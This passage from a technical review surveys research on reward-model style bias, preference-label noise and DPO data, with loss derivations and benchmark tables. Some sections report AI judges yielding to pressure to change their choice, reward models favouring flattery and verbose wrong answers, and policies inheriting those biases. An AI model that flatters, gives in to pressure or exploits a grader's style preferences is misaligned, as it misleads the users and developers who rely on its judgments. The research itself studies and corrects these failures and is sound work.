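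Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built a benchmark that separates correctness from style. GPT-4o wrote both answers in most pairs, so authorship gives nothing away. For chat questions, the researchers got it to put a factual error into a correct answer, and people checked the results. For maths and code, they sampled solutions until they had a right one and a wrong one. They then produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, in three groups:

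- Easy: the right answer is the more detailed or more heavily formatted one.
- Normal: both answers have the same style.
- Hard: the wrong answer is the more detailed or more heavily formatted one.

A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three. In one example, a correct description of Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the description wrong, lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a few words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised the score to 4.66.

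The benchmark also gives some evidence that policies pick up a reward model's bias. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models and the policies trained against them. The better a reward model did on the Hard chat comparisons, the less its policy's results depended on length and formatting. With only four models, the evidence is suggestive at best.

### Penalising the correlation with style

Instead of adding pairs, a developer can change the loss. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose a method called PRISM, which aims to make the score invariant to surface traits. A program measures each answer's length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates traits such as flattery. With m for the margin, the loss is

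L = −log σ(m − λ₁K) + λ₂C.

K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar traits and close to 0 when they differ a lot. C is the sum of the squared correlations between the scores and each trait within a training batch.

Subtracting λ₁K means that pairs whose answers look alike need a larger margin. For a given set of trait measurements, this changes only how much the pair counts, from σ(−m) to σ(λ₁K − m). Ye and colleagues never set λ₁ above 0.1, so the increase is at most about 10%, and the correlation penalty probably accounts for most of the method's effect.

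PRISM scored 87.8 on RewardBench with Llama-3-8B, compared with 84.7 for ordinary training of the same base model. The scores it gave to answers in RM-Bench had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery. But its accuracy was 90.6% on Easy comparisons and only 46.9% on Hard ones, so style still affected its scores.

One likely reason is that the correlation mixes answers to different prompts, whereas a reward model has to rank answers to the same prompt. If prompts that need long answers tend to get lower scores, the correlation can be zero even though the longer answer to each prompt still scores higher. Ye and colleagues also don't include Markdown formatting, which RM-Bench varies, in their list of traits. They report that policies trained with PRISM's scores won more comparisons against GPT-4 with answers of moderate length.

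### Changing how much each pair counts

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the loss and changes the weights of the pairs during training. Before training, simple rules create stripped versions of each chosen answer, without features such as formatting or filler phrases. The training software then measures how much the margin changes when a stripped version replaces the original. If the margin falls from 1.5 to 0.9, for example, the change of 0.6 reduces the pair's weight from 1 to 0.4. If the stripped version scores below the rejected answer, the weight falls further, but never below 0.1.

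On the Hard comparisons, DynaCF raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on the Easy comparisons barely changed. When the weights were computed only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy on Hard comparisons was 38.5%, worse than with no reweighting, presumably because the model had not yet learned the bias that the weights were meant to detect. Updating the weights more often gave steadily better results.

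Patterning, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses fixed weights derived from a reward model that has already learned the bias. It estimates how giving each training pair more weight would change that model's loss on the three groups in RM-Bench. A new model then trains with weights chosen to make the Hard comparisons easier and the Easy ones harder. Over five runs with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy on Hard comparisons rose by an average of 14.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2. The weights were chosen using RM-Bench, so this test is less independent than DynaCF's. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, fell by 1.4 points.

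The reweighting also made the reward model worse at judging responses to harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal in these cases, but its accuracy on the Easy comparisons of this kind dropped from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to about 2,100 training pairs, out of 74,508, in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. Because these rejected answers are both short and wrong, a method that gives such pairs less weight to reduce length bias can also weaken the model's training against needless refusals.

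DynaCF may overlook some harmful pairs because it strips style from only the chosen answer. It doesn't test whether a rejected answer lost because it was blunt or plain.

### Where reward models stand now

The largest gains on RM-Bench have come from better data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on 26 million pairs selected from a larger pool with human and automated checks. A variant added discarded pairs with their labels swapped.

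| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama-3.1-8B, best average in 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| PRISM, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6 | 76.3 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
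| The same with relabelled pairs added | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The Normal column shows how well a model detects errors when style neither helps nor misleads it. Patterning reduced the style bias without improving error detection. DynaCF improved error detection a little, and the curated data improved it a lot. Model size and the choice of base model also matter. The smallest model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 78.0% on Normal comparisons and only 54.8% on Hard ones.

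In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe an 8-billion-parameter reward model that writes out the differences between two answers before choosing one, and averages 76.1% on RM-Bench. They say their overall results beat those of all open reward models, but their comparison omits Skywork-Reward-V2, whose best model averages 96.0%. *Skill-RM* (2026), which gives a general language model a set of evaluation procedures, reports 91.5%. RightDiff does use far less data, about 55,000 comparisons.

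Reward models that score high on RM-Bench may still miss subtle mistakes. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models have more trouble detecting factual errors a model makes naturally than errors it is told to make, like those in RM-Bench's chat questions. Formal mathematics is harder still. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), no listed model picked the correct proof over a minimally altered one more than 46% of the time. When the flawed proof was verbose, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 60%, but seven models built as judges scored between 0% and 22%. Skywork-Reward-V2 isn't among the models listed.

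### When people really do prefer the style

Some style traits are worth rewarding. A numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, and people favoured lists about as often as the reward models did. Fine-tuning the models against lists either slightly reduced their agreement with people or left it unchanged. A reasonable aim is therefore for reward models to favour a trait about as often as people do. This would still require a large correction for length.

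PRISM can penalise too much. It reduces the correlation between a reward model's scores and certain traits, and Ye and colleagues include helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4o, among those traits, even though a good reward model's scores should correlate with helpfulness.

Whether a style is appropriate also depends on the prompt. In RightDiff's training data, length and formatting count only when the user asks for them. This works well for a request for three bullet points, but a writer who organises a confusing answer without being asked gets no credit. Reward models can also learn preferences beyond style. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether they follow the preferences of particular users. Classifiers given only stylistic features were right at most 65% of the time, and the reward models' preferences persisted after rewording.

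Flattery is a different problem because people's votes may not be the right standard. The judges in Bharadwaj's study favoured the flattering answer about half the time, so a reward model that matched them would often reward flattery. A developer who wants honest answers has to label those pairs by their own rule, even when many users would choose differently.

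## When the rejected answer is the better one

Swapping the two answers in a pair reverses the training step, so the model moves toward the answer it should have moved away from. Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* that fixing a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset changed the preferred answer in nearly half of its examples, and that people found the bug only months after release, by reading the data.

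Most label noise comes from inattention, misunderstanding or bias. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *RE-PO* that estimates often put the share of corrupted or inconsistent pairs at 20% to 40%. A wrong label doesn't always cause visible harm, and Lee's pairs that preferred a wrong answer to a right one even raised maths scores. It therefore matters how many labels are wrong and which pairs they belong to.

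### Do people notice a swapped choice?

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a site for paid online studies, and had each compare 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. After some choices, Wu showed participants their selected answer on a new page and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, Wu instead showed the rejected answer and presented it as the participant's choice.

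Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One participant had picked an explanation that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. In 21% of all swapped trials, the participant's justification relied on the substituted answer. In 34.5% it matched the answer they had originally picked, and in 35.5% it was too vague to trace to either answer.

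The study suggests that people often hold these preferences weakly. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because ordinary labelling software records the original choice and nobody swaps it afterwards. The original choices are more direct evidence of noise, since they agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the dataset's labellers about 63% of the time, and Wu infers from this that 10–15% of the labels are wrong. I think this is too low, because 63% agreement implies an error rate of about 24% if both groups err independently and equally often.

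Language models that act as judges are also vulnerable to pressure to change their choice. Wu had fifteen models compare answers and then told them they had picked the other one. Nine of them accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. But when Wu named their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. Labelling software rarely sends such requests, so this weakness matters most when the prompt hints at which answer the developer expects to win.

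### Smaller margins, similar accuracy

Wu then trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) as reward models on HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, after randomly swapping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

The average margin on the test pairs halved at an estimated 16.3% swaps for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy hardly changed at first, falling 0.9 points at 10% swaps, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. It dropped to chance only at 50%, a loss of 17.4 points.

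A short calculation shows why margins shrink before accuracy does. Let p be the probability that the label favours the first answer. Swapping a share e of the labels at random changes this probability to

p_e = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), so p_e − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

As long as the swap rate e is below ½, the more popular answer keeps a smaller lead. For example, if labellers favour one answer 95% of the time, the ideal margin is log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. If 20% of pairs are swapped, the margin falls to log(0.77/0.23) = 1.21. With unlimited data, a reward model would still rank every pair the same way.

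By the same formula, ideal margins fall to half their size without swaps at or before the point where 25% of pairs are swapped. Gemma's margins took more swaps to halve, so they can't have matched the label probabilities at every noise level. Wu suggests that larger models may resist noise better, but the two models also differ in architecture and learning rate.

Smaller margins aren't a serious problem in themselves, because a developer can compensate by lowering the penalty β. Halving every score has the same effect on reinforcement learning as doubling β. Changes in ranking are worse. With 10% of the training pairs swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, although its accuracy barely changed. Some of these differences would probably appear between any two training runs.

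### Swapping the closest pairs

In another experiment, Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. Swapping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping the large-margin pairs left most of it intact. DeBERTa changed its ranking on 40% of test pairs after the small-margin swaps and 23% after the large-margin swaps, compared with 20% after random swaps.

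Concentrating the errors in one kind of pair causes part of the damage. Random swaps leave 70% of the labels unchanged for every kind of pair. If all the closest pairs have their labels swapped instead, e is 1 for those pairs, the factor 1 − 2e is −1, and training on them consistently pushes the model toward the opposite preference.

The same reversal happens when all the clearest pairs are swapped, so concentration doesn't explain why the closest pairs matter more. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing most to what a reward model learns. This is plausible, since the weight σ(−m) is 0.5 for a pair with no margin and 0.02 for one with a margin of 4. A model that has learned to judge small differences can usually judge large ones too, but the reverse is less likely.

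However, the weight is also a reason to expect the opposite result. Swapping the label of the pair with a margin of 4 changes its margin to −4 and its weight to 0.98, while the close pair's weight stays near 0.5. A swapped clear pair should therefore push the model harder in the wrong direction than a swapped close pair. Wu didn't test the explanation, so I want to see the result replicated, ideally with several people's votes to measure how close each pair is.

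### Length and the best of 64

The reward models relied more on length as the noise increased. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% of the labels swapped, and 0.29 with 30% swapped. Random swaps weaken every real pattern in the labels by the same factor, but a network can still learn a simple pattern such as length when the noise hides subtler ones.

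At 50% swaps the ordinary correlation fell back to 0.15, but the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, reached 0.39. Those labels contain no information, so they can't have taught the model to prefer long answers. The model may have had this preference before training, and Wu could check by scoring the same answers with an untrained reward model.

To see how label noise affects the choice of answers, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and took the one each reward model scored highest. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the chosen answers. Its own choices scored 0.335 higher than a random pick, while those of the model trained with 50% of the labels swapped scored about the same as a random pick.

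Every reward model, even the one trained on pure noise, gave its chosen answers higher scores as it had more to choose from, because adding candidates can't lower the maximum. A developer who watches only those scores would therefore see steady progress. However, the test measures agreement with one reward model, and people might have judged the chosen answers differently.

### Two corrections for a known error rate

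A developer who knows how often labels are wrong can compensate by changing the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) analyse two ways to do this in *Provably Robust DPO*. Let e < ½ be the probability that a label is wrong. Let L = −log σ(m) be the loss with the label as given, and L′ = −log σ(−m) the loss with the label reversed.

The policy's predicted probability of the observed label is now (1 − e)σ(m) + eσ(−m), because the label may be right or wrong. The exact loss is the negative logarithm of this sum. By Jensen's inequality, it is never larger than the weighted average

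L_cons = (1 − e)L + eL′.

This is the conservative loss, which Mitchell proposed in 2023. Because L′ = L + m, the loss equals L + em, so the weight on the pair is σ(−m) − e instead of σ(−m). At e = 0.2, the weight reaches zero at a margin of log 4 ≈ 1.39, and beyond that training narrows the margin. The conservative loss limits how confident the model becomes in any label, but it doesn't recover the loss that correct labels would give.

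The unbiased loss does recover it on average. Write ℓ for the loss with the correct label and ℓ′ for the loss with the wrong one. A label is correct with probability 1 − e, so

E[L] = (1 − e)ℓ + eℓ′ and E[L′] = eℓ + (1 − e)ℓ′.

To cancel ℓ′, multiply the first equation by 1 − e and the second by e, then subtract:

(1 − e)E[L] − eE[L′] = [(1 − e)² − e²]ℓ + [e(1 − e) − e(1 − e)]ℓ′ = (1 − 2e)ℓ.

Dividing by 1 − 2e gives the unbiased loss:

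L_unb = [(1 − e)L − eL′]/(1 − 2e), with E[L_unb] = ℓ.

For example, suppose e = 0.2 and the policy prefers the better answer by a margin of 2. Then ℓ = 0.13 and ℓ′ = 2.13.

| Loss | Correct label (80%) | Wrong label (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.53 |
| Conservative | 0.53 | 1.73 | 0.77 |
| Unbiased | −0.54 | 2.79 | 0.13 |

The unbiased loss averages 0.13, the same as the DPO loss with correct labels, but it varies more from label to label. Chowdhury and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, it needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data as DPO with correct labels. That is 2.8 times as much at e = 0.2 and 25 times as much at e = 0.4.

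The unbiased loss also equals L − em/(1 − 2e), so it keeps falling as the margin m grows. On a finite dataset, a large network can keep lowering it by memorising every label, including the wrong ones. The loss is unbiased only on average over possible label errors, so its unbiasedness doesn't prevent the network from memorising the errors in a particular dataset.

In the most favourable test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews after swapping 40% of the labels at random. DPO scored 0.99 with correct labels. With the swapped labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, the conservative loss 0.83 and the unbiased loss 0.99. They knew the true error rate in this test but had to guess it on HH-RLHF, where e = 0.1 worked best. With that setting, the unbiased loss improved Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51.2% over the SFT model, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for the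 conservative loss.

### When some pairs attract more errors

Both corrections assume the same error rate for every pair. Real errors are probably more common on close pairs, where the labeller has less evidence for choosing one answer over the other. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) makes a similar assumption about labels that mark which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference, simulating more errors when the two preferences are about equally strong.

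Suppose half the pairs are close and have wrong labels 35% of the time, and half are clear and have wrong labels 5% of the time. The average rate is 20%, so a developer sets e = 0.2. If r is the true rate for a given kind of pair, the expected unbiased loss is

[(1 − e − r)ℓ + (r − e)ℓ′]/(1 − 2e).

For the close pairs, this is 0.75ℓ + 0.25ℓ′, which is what DPO would give if a quarter of the labels were wrong. For the clear pairs, it is 1.25ℓ − 0.25ℓ′, which falls without limit as the margin grows. The error rate is right on average, but the loss corrects the close pairs too little and the clear pairs too much. The conservative loss has a related problem because it sets the same limit on confidence for both kinds of pair.

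Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested errors that depend on the pair. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback and swapped labels according to features such as answer length. Their method, FA-DPO, trains a small logistic model to predict each pair's error rate and uses that rate in the exact loss. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test pairs.

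| Method | No added swaps | 20% swapped | 40% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Conservative loss | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| Unbiased loss | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

With 40% of the labels swapped, the unbiased loss did worse than guessing. FA-DPO's performance barely dropped, but the test favored it because a logistic model also decided which labels to swap. The differences in generated text were smaller. The DPO model's answers beat the SFT model's 64.4% of the time at 40% swaps, down from 67.0% without added swaps, while FA-DPO reached 69.8%.

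### Estimating which labels are right

RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, doesn't need features that predict errors. It estimates whether each label is right from the policy's own margin and the labeller's reliability η, the share of that person's labels that are correct. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label is right is

w = ησ(m)/[ησ(m) + (1 − η)σ(−m)].

The loss for the pair is wL + (1 − w)L′, which is the conservative loss with a separate error rate, 1 − w, for each pair. Training repeatedly updates w using the current policy, and η using the average of that labeller's w values.

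The weight on the pair is w − σ(m). The table compares it with DPO's weight for a labeller with η = 0.9.

| Margin | Confidence in the label, w | RE-PO's weight | DPO's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| −5 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

If η is above ½ and w comes from the current policy, RE-PO's weight is always positive. The method therefore ignores a label with a very low w instead of reversing it, and the policy has to learn the right preference from other pairs. This contradicts Cao and colleagues' claim that a very low w turns training toward the opposite preference.

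In one preference pair, the prompt describes a South Korean film and asks for only the number of its category. Both answers correctly begin with 13, the number for films. The rejected answer then adds a short explanation, while the chosen answer invents more texts and classifies them, sometimes wrongly. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that the preference label was right, which seems reasonable because the rejected answer is much closer to what the prompt asked for.

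Cao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback prompts and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges answers against a reference. The length-corrected win rate was 35.5% for DPO with RE-PO, 28.5% for DPO alone, 29.7% with the conservative loss and 28.1% with the unbiased loss. On Llama-3-8B, RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 40.8% to 44.1%.

The 7-point gain on Mistral is probably overstated, because it comes from the best of several settings that the team compared on the same benchmark. The other settings gained between 1.6 and 4.9 points. RE-PO also raised the win rate on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified human labellers, by 3.0 points for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama.

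RE-PO's weakness is that it relies on the policy to assess the labels. If the policy already favours flattering answers, for instance, RE-PO may treat the labels that would correct this as unreliable. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method might fail if the starting model is badly misaligned.

No method can reliably recognise a wrong label on a close pair from that label alone. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves this for a judge who knows the true margin d and starts by assuming that the label is as likely to be swapped as not. Even the best such judge errs with probability 1/(1 + exp|d|), which is 38% at a margin of 0.5 and 2% at a margin of 4. If Wu is right that errors on close pairs do the most damage, these methods are worst at correcting the most damaging errors.

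Luo and colleagues' own method gives a label full weight if the policy agrees with it or contradicts it only mildly. Beyond that, the method lowers the label's weight as the contradiction gets stronger, and it can reverse the labels that the policy contradicts most strongly. The method's win rate didn't fall when the share of swapped labels rose from 10% to 30%, and it was higher than that of DPO trained without swaps. The original labels may have contained errors too.

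A developer can collect more votes on close pairs, but the error rate falls slowly as votes are added. If each person is wrong 35% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three is still wrong 28% of the time.

### False negatives in contrastive learning

Contrastive learning on images has a similar problem. Developers usually draw the negatives at random, so a photo of a dog may get another dog photo as a negative. Training then pushes the representations of the two photos apart. With ten equally common classes, an average of one negative in ten is false because it belongs to the same class as the original photo.

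Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, correct for this without finding the false negatives. Let τ be the share of random images that belong to the same class, A the average similarity term for random images, and A⁺ the average for images known to match, such as two versions of the same photo. The average for true negatives is then

A⁻ = (A − τA⁺)/(1 − τ).

Like the unbiased preference loss, Chuang and colleagues' loss subtracts the expected contribution of the wrong examples and rescales the rest. It improved accuracy on the image dataset STL10 by 4.26%. With finite samples, the subtraction can give an impossibly low value, so they set a floor. The unbiased preference loss has no floor, so it can reward ever larger margins.

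*I-Con* (2025) suggests adding uncertainty to the targets rather than changing the network's predictions. This is closer to the conservative loss, which also treats the label as uncertain.

A false negative can be worse than the matching example and still be similar enough that the network shouldn't push it away. Preference data contain many rejected answers like this, which are acceptable but slightly worse than the chosen ones. Their labels are correct, so correcting for label noise won't stop DPO from lowering their probability relative to the chosen answers.

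Hard negatives, which resemble the match, are more likely to be false negatives, meaning matches wrongly treated as non-matches. In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2020), choosing hard negatives and correcting for false ones gave the highest accuracy on STL10, better than either step alone. A developer who picks rejected answers that resemble the chosen ones runs the same risk of mislabeling, and so has more reason to check the labels.

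## What happens when only the rejected answers are changed

Most of the experiments described so far changed other things along with the rejected answers, often the chosen answers or the prompts, so it is hard to tell how much the rejected answers contributed. The direct test keeps the prompts, chosen answers and training settings the same and changes only the rejected answers.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that failures from much smaller models worked better as rejected answers than the student's own failures. A strong teacher model wrote the chosen answers in both cases. Using the student's own failures is common because they seem to be the mistakes it most needs to unlearn.

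### The student's failures and a smaller model's

The students were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the task was to write short programs for problems from the KodCode dataset. Each student went through SFT on 75,752 GPT-4o solutions, then DPO on preference pairs for 24,248 other problems. In every pair, the chosen answer was a GPT-4o solution that passed the unit tests, and the rejected answer was a program that failed at least one.

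The rejected programs came from the student after its SFT, from the original Qwen model of the same size, or from a smaller Qwen model. The table shows the percentage of sampled answers that passed the tests on 5,000 new problems.

| Student | Before DPO | More SFT on the chosen answers | DPO, student's failures | DPO, original model's failures | DPO, smaller models' failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
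| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 57.4–58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 61.6–62.6 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 64.7–65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 66.7–67.5 |

In all 18 combinations of a student and a smaller model, rejected answers from the smaller model worked better than both kinds of same-size failure. DPO on the student's own failures made the 7B and 14B models worse, and three of the four students would have done better with more SFT and no rejected answers.

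Cai and colleagues also trained a 14B student on a mix of rejected answers, using failures from Llama-3.2-1B for a random share of the prompts and failures from the original 14B model for the rest. The pass rate was 59.73% with no Llama failures, 61.58% with Llama failures on a quarter of the prompts, 62.04% on half, 62.67% on three quarters and 63.28% on all of them. The steady rise makes it unlikely that one lucky run explains the result.

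Sampling from the smaller models also took less compute, between 0.9% and 50.1% of what the same-size model needed, by an estimate based on parameters and tokens.

The advantage was less consistent in mathematics, where DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chosen solutions. On MATH-500, 11 of 14 smaller Qwen sources of rejected answers beat both kinds of same-size failure, but only one of four did so for the 72B student.

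### More reliable rather than more capable

The pass rates above come from answers sampled with some randomness. Other measures in the same experiment show a much smaller gap, as in these results for the 14B student:

| Rejected answers from | One sampled answer passes | The answer from always taking the likeliest token passes | At least one of four samples passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student after SFT | 58.2% | 63.3% | 73.7% |
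| The original 14B model | 59.6% | 62.0% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.6% | 64.3% | 74.0% |

The student trained on its own failures could solve almost as many problems as the one trained on the 3B model's failures, but it solved them less reliably. For the 72B student, the advantage of using smaller models' failures disappeared when the student always took the most likely token. Those failures gave 68.1% to 68.6%, and the original model's failures gave 68.3%. The choice of rejected answers therefore seems to have changed how widely the students spread their probability more than what they could solve. The squeezing effect, discussed below, is a possible explanation.

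### Gibberish, moved failures and shuffled code

A failed program could help because the student learns to avoid its particular mistake. Cai and colleagues tested this by removing more and more of what makes a failure informative. They started from the best smaller source for each student and built three kinds of substitute:

- They moved each failed program to a different prompt, renamed its main function to fit, and kept it only if it failed the new prompt's tests.
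- They took these moved programs and shuffled the tokens, which destroyed the syntax and any recognisable mistake but kept the vocabulary.
- They replaced every rejected answer with gibberish of the same length.

| Rejected answers | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only SFT on the chosen answers | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| Gibberish | 57.4 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.2 |
| Moved and shuffled programs | 57.9 | 61.7 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
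| Moved programs | 58.6 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 66.4 |
| Failed programs on their own prompts | 58.5 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |

Using gibberish as the rejected answers was hardly better than having no rejected answers, except for the 7B student. This shows that DPO needs more than arbitrary text as the rejected answer.

The moved programs are wrong for their new prompts mostly because they solve a different problem. They still produced all of the gain over gibberish for the 7B student, 61% for the 14B student, 72% for the 32B student and about half for the 72B student. Much of what the students learned was therefore not about the mistakes smaller models make on particular problems.

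All four students scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher with shuffled programs as the rejected answers than with gibberish, even though shuffled programs contain no identifiable mistake. A student can learn from them only which tokens to use more or less often, such as those the smaller model uses often and GPT-4o rarely uses. This is close to the authorship cue described earlier, although here the students wrote better programs.

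The result for the shuffled programs has another possible explanation. Gibberish is so easy to recognise that its score fell furthest during training. As the score falls, the pair's weight shrinks, so the student also stops learning from the chosen answer. Shuffled code may keep the weight up for longer. Training with a fixed weight on every pair would distinguish between the two explanations.

Models can still learn from specific errors. In the RISE experiments, where the two answers differed by about ten tokens, the planted kinds of error became rarer. By contrast, a failed program by another model differs from GPT-4o's solution almost everywhere, so its bug is a small part of the difference. To correct a particular error, a developer has to make it account for most of the difference between the two answers.

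### Why a near miss can teach less than neutral text

To explain why some failures help more than others, Cai and colleagues use a linear model of DPO much like the one in the first section. Each answer has a fixed feature vector φ(x, y), and training adjusts a vector v that starts at zero:

π_v(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(v · φ(x, y)).

As before, each training step moves v along the difference between the two answers' features.

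The example is a function that returns the largest number in a list, even when every number is negative. Two features describe each program. The first is +1 if the program picks the maximum and −1 if it picks the minimum. The second is 1 if the program wrongly treats zero as the lowest possible result.

| Answer | Result for the list −3, −1 | Features | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: max(xs) | −1 | (1, 0) | – |
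| Rejected: min(xs) | −3 | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Rejected: max(0, max(xs)) | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Rejected: text unrelated to the task | – | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

The model learns to pick the maximum when the rejected answer returns the minimum. If the rejected answer is instead the nearly correct `max(0, max(xs))`, the model learns to drop the lower limit of zero but learns nothing about picking the maximum, because the chosen and rejected answers both do that.

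Which lesson is worth more depends on the student. Let û be the direction, scaled to length 1, in which a small change to v improves the student's pass rate fastest. The value of a rejected answer compared with neutral text is

k = û · (φ_neutral − φ_rejected).

This value is û₁ for the minimum and −û₁ − û₂ for the near miss. If the student mainly needs to learn to pick the maximum, with û = (0.8, −0.6), the minimum has a value of 0.8 and the near miss −0.2. The near miss is worse than unrelated text here because it cancels what the student would otherwise learn from the chosen answer. It is the best of the three only when removing the zero limit matters more than twice as much as picking the maximum.

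The theory turns these values into a guarantee. Write κ for the average of k over all the rejected answers from a source, and τ for the sum of the step sizes. Compared with training on the neutral answers, the gain in expected pass rate is at least

½βτ‖u‖κ − E,

where u is û before scaling and the error term E grows no faster than τ². With small enough steps, any source with a positive κ therefore beats the neutral answers.

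The guarantee is of little use for a full training run, where E may be large. Nobody can measure û or κ in a real student, so the theory can't be used to choose in advance which model's failures to use. Under the theory, the κ of a mixture of two sources is also the weighted average of their κ values, but in the Llama experiment, replacing the first quarter of the failures produced about half of the total improvement.

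### Selecting failures by likelihood

The theory suggested one property that a developer can measure. If near misses are also the failures that the student finds likely, then picking unlikely failures should help. Cai and colleagues drew eight candidates per prompt from each source and computed each one's average log-probability per token under the reference model. They then selected a likely, an unlikely or a random candidate. To keep the comparison fair, they used only prompts where all three picks passed the same fraction of tests and differed in length by at most 32 tokens. That left 20,136 prompts. The 14B student's pass rates were:

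| Source of the failures | Unlikely picks | Random picks | Likely picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 63.34% | 63.08% | 62.75% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.14% | 62.39% | 61.88% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.12% | 62.86% | 62.66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.10% | 62.07% | 61.47% |
| Original 14B model | 59.91% | 59.42% | 59.46% |

Unlikely failures beat likely ones for every source, which would happen by chance one time in 32. Most of the differences are about half a point, which is about as much as the scores moved when the team repeated the main experiment with randomly picked failures on these prompts. The consistency across sources is therefore more convincing than any single row.

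But likelihood explains little of the advantage of using smaller models' failures. The 7B model's failures were slightly more likely under the 14B student's reference model than the original 14B model's failures were, yet training on them produced a student that scored 2 points higher. Even training on the 7B model's likely failures beat training on the 14B model's unlikely ones by 1.6 points. Something else makes same-size failures poor rejected answers, and Cai and colleagues haven't identified it.

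Likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answers become less likely during training, occurred with every source of rejected answers, but its size had almost no correlation with the student's improvement. Reward calibration, which rebalances the pushes on the chosen and rejected answers, didn't close the gap between sources. When the student always took the most likely token, calibration left its pass rate unchanged at 64.3% with the 3B model's failures, raised it from 62.0% to 62.5% with the original model's failures, and lowered it from 63.3% to 62.2% with the student's own.

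### The case that chosen answers matter more

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that the quality of the chosen answers largely determines the result and that the rejected answers have a limited effect. Part of the argument is a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. If π⁺ and π⁻ are the distributions of chosen and rejected answers, and the two answers in a pair are drawn independently, the optimum is

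π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [π⁺(y | x)/π⁻(y | x)]^(1/β).

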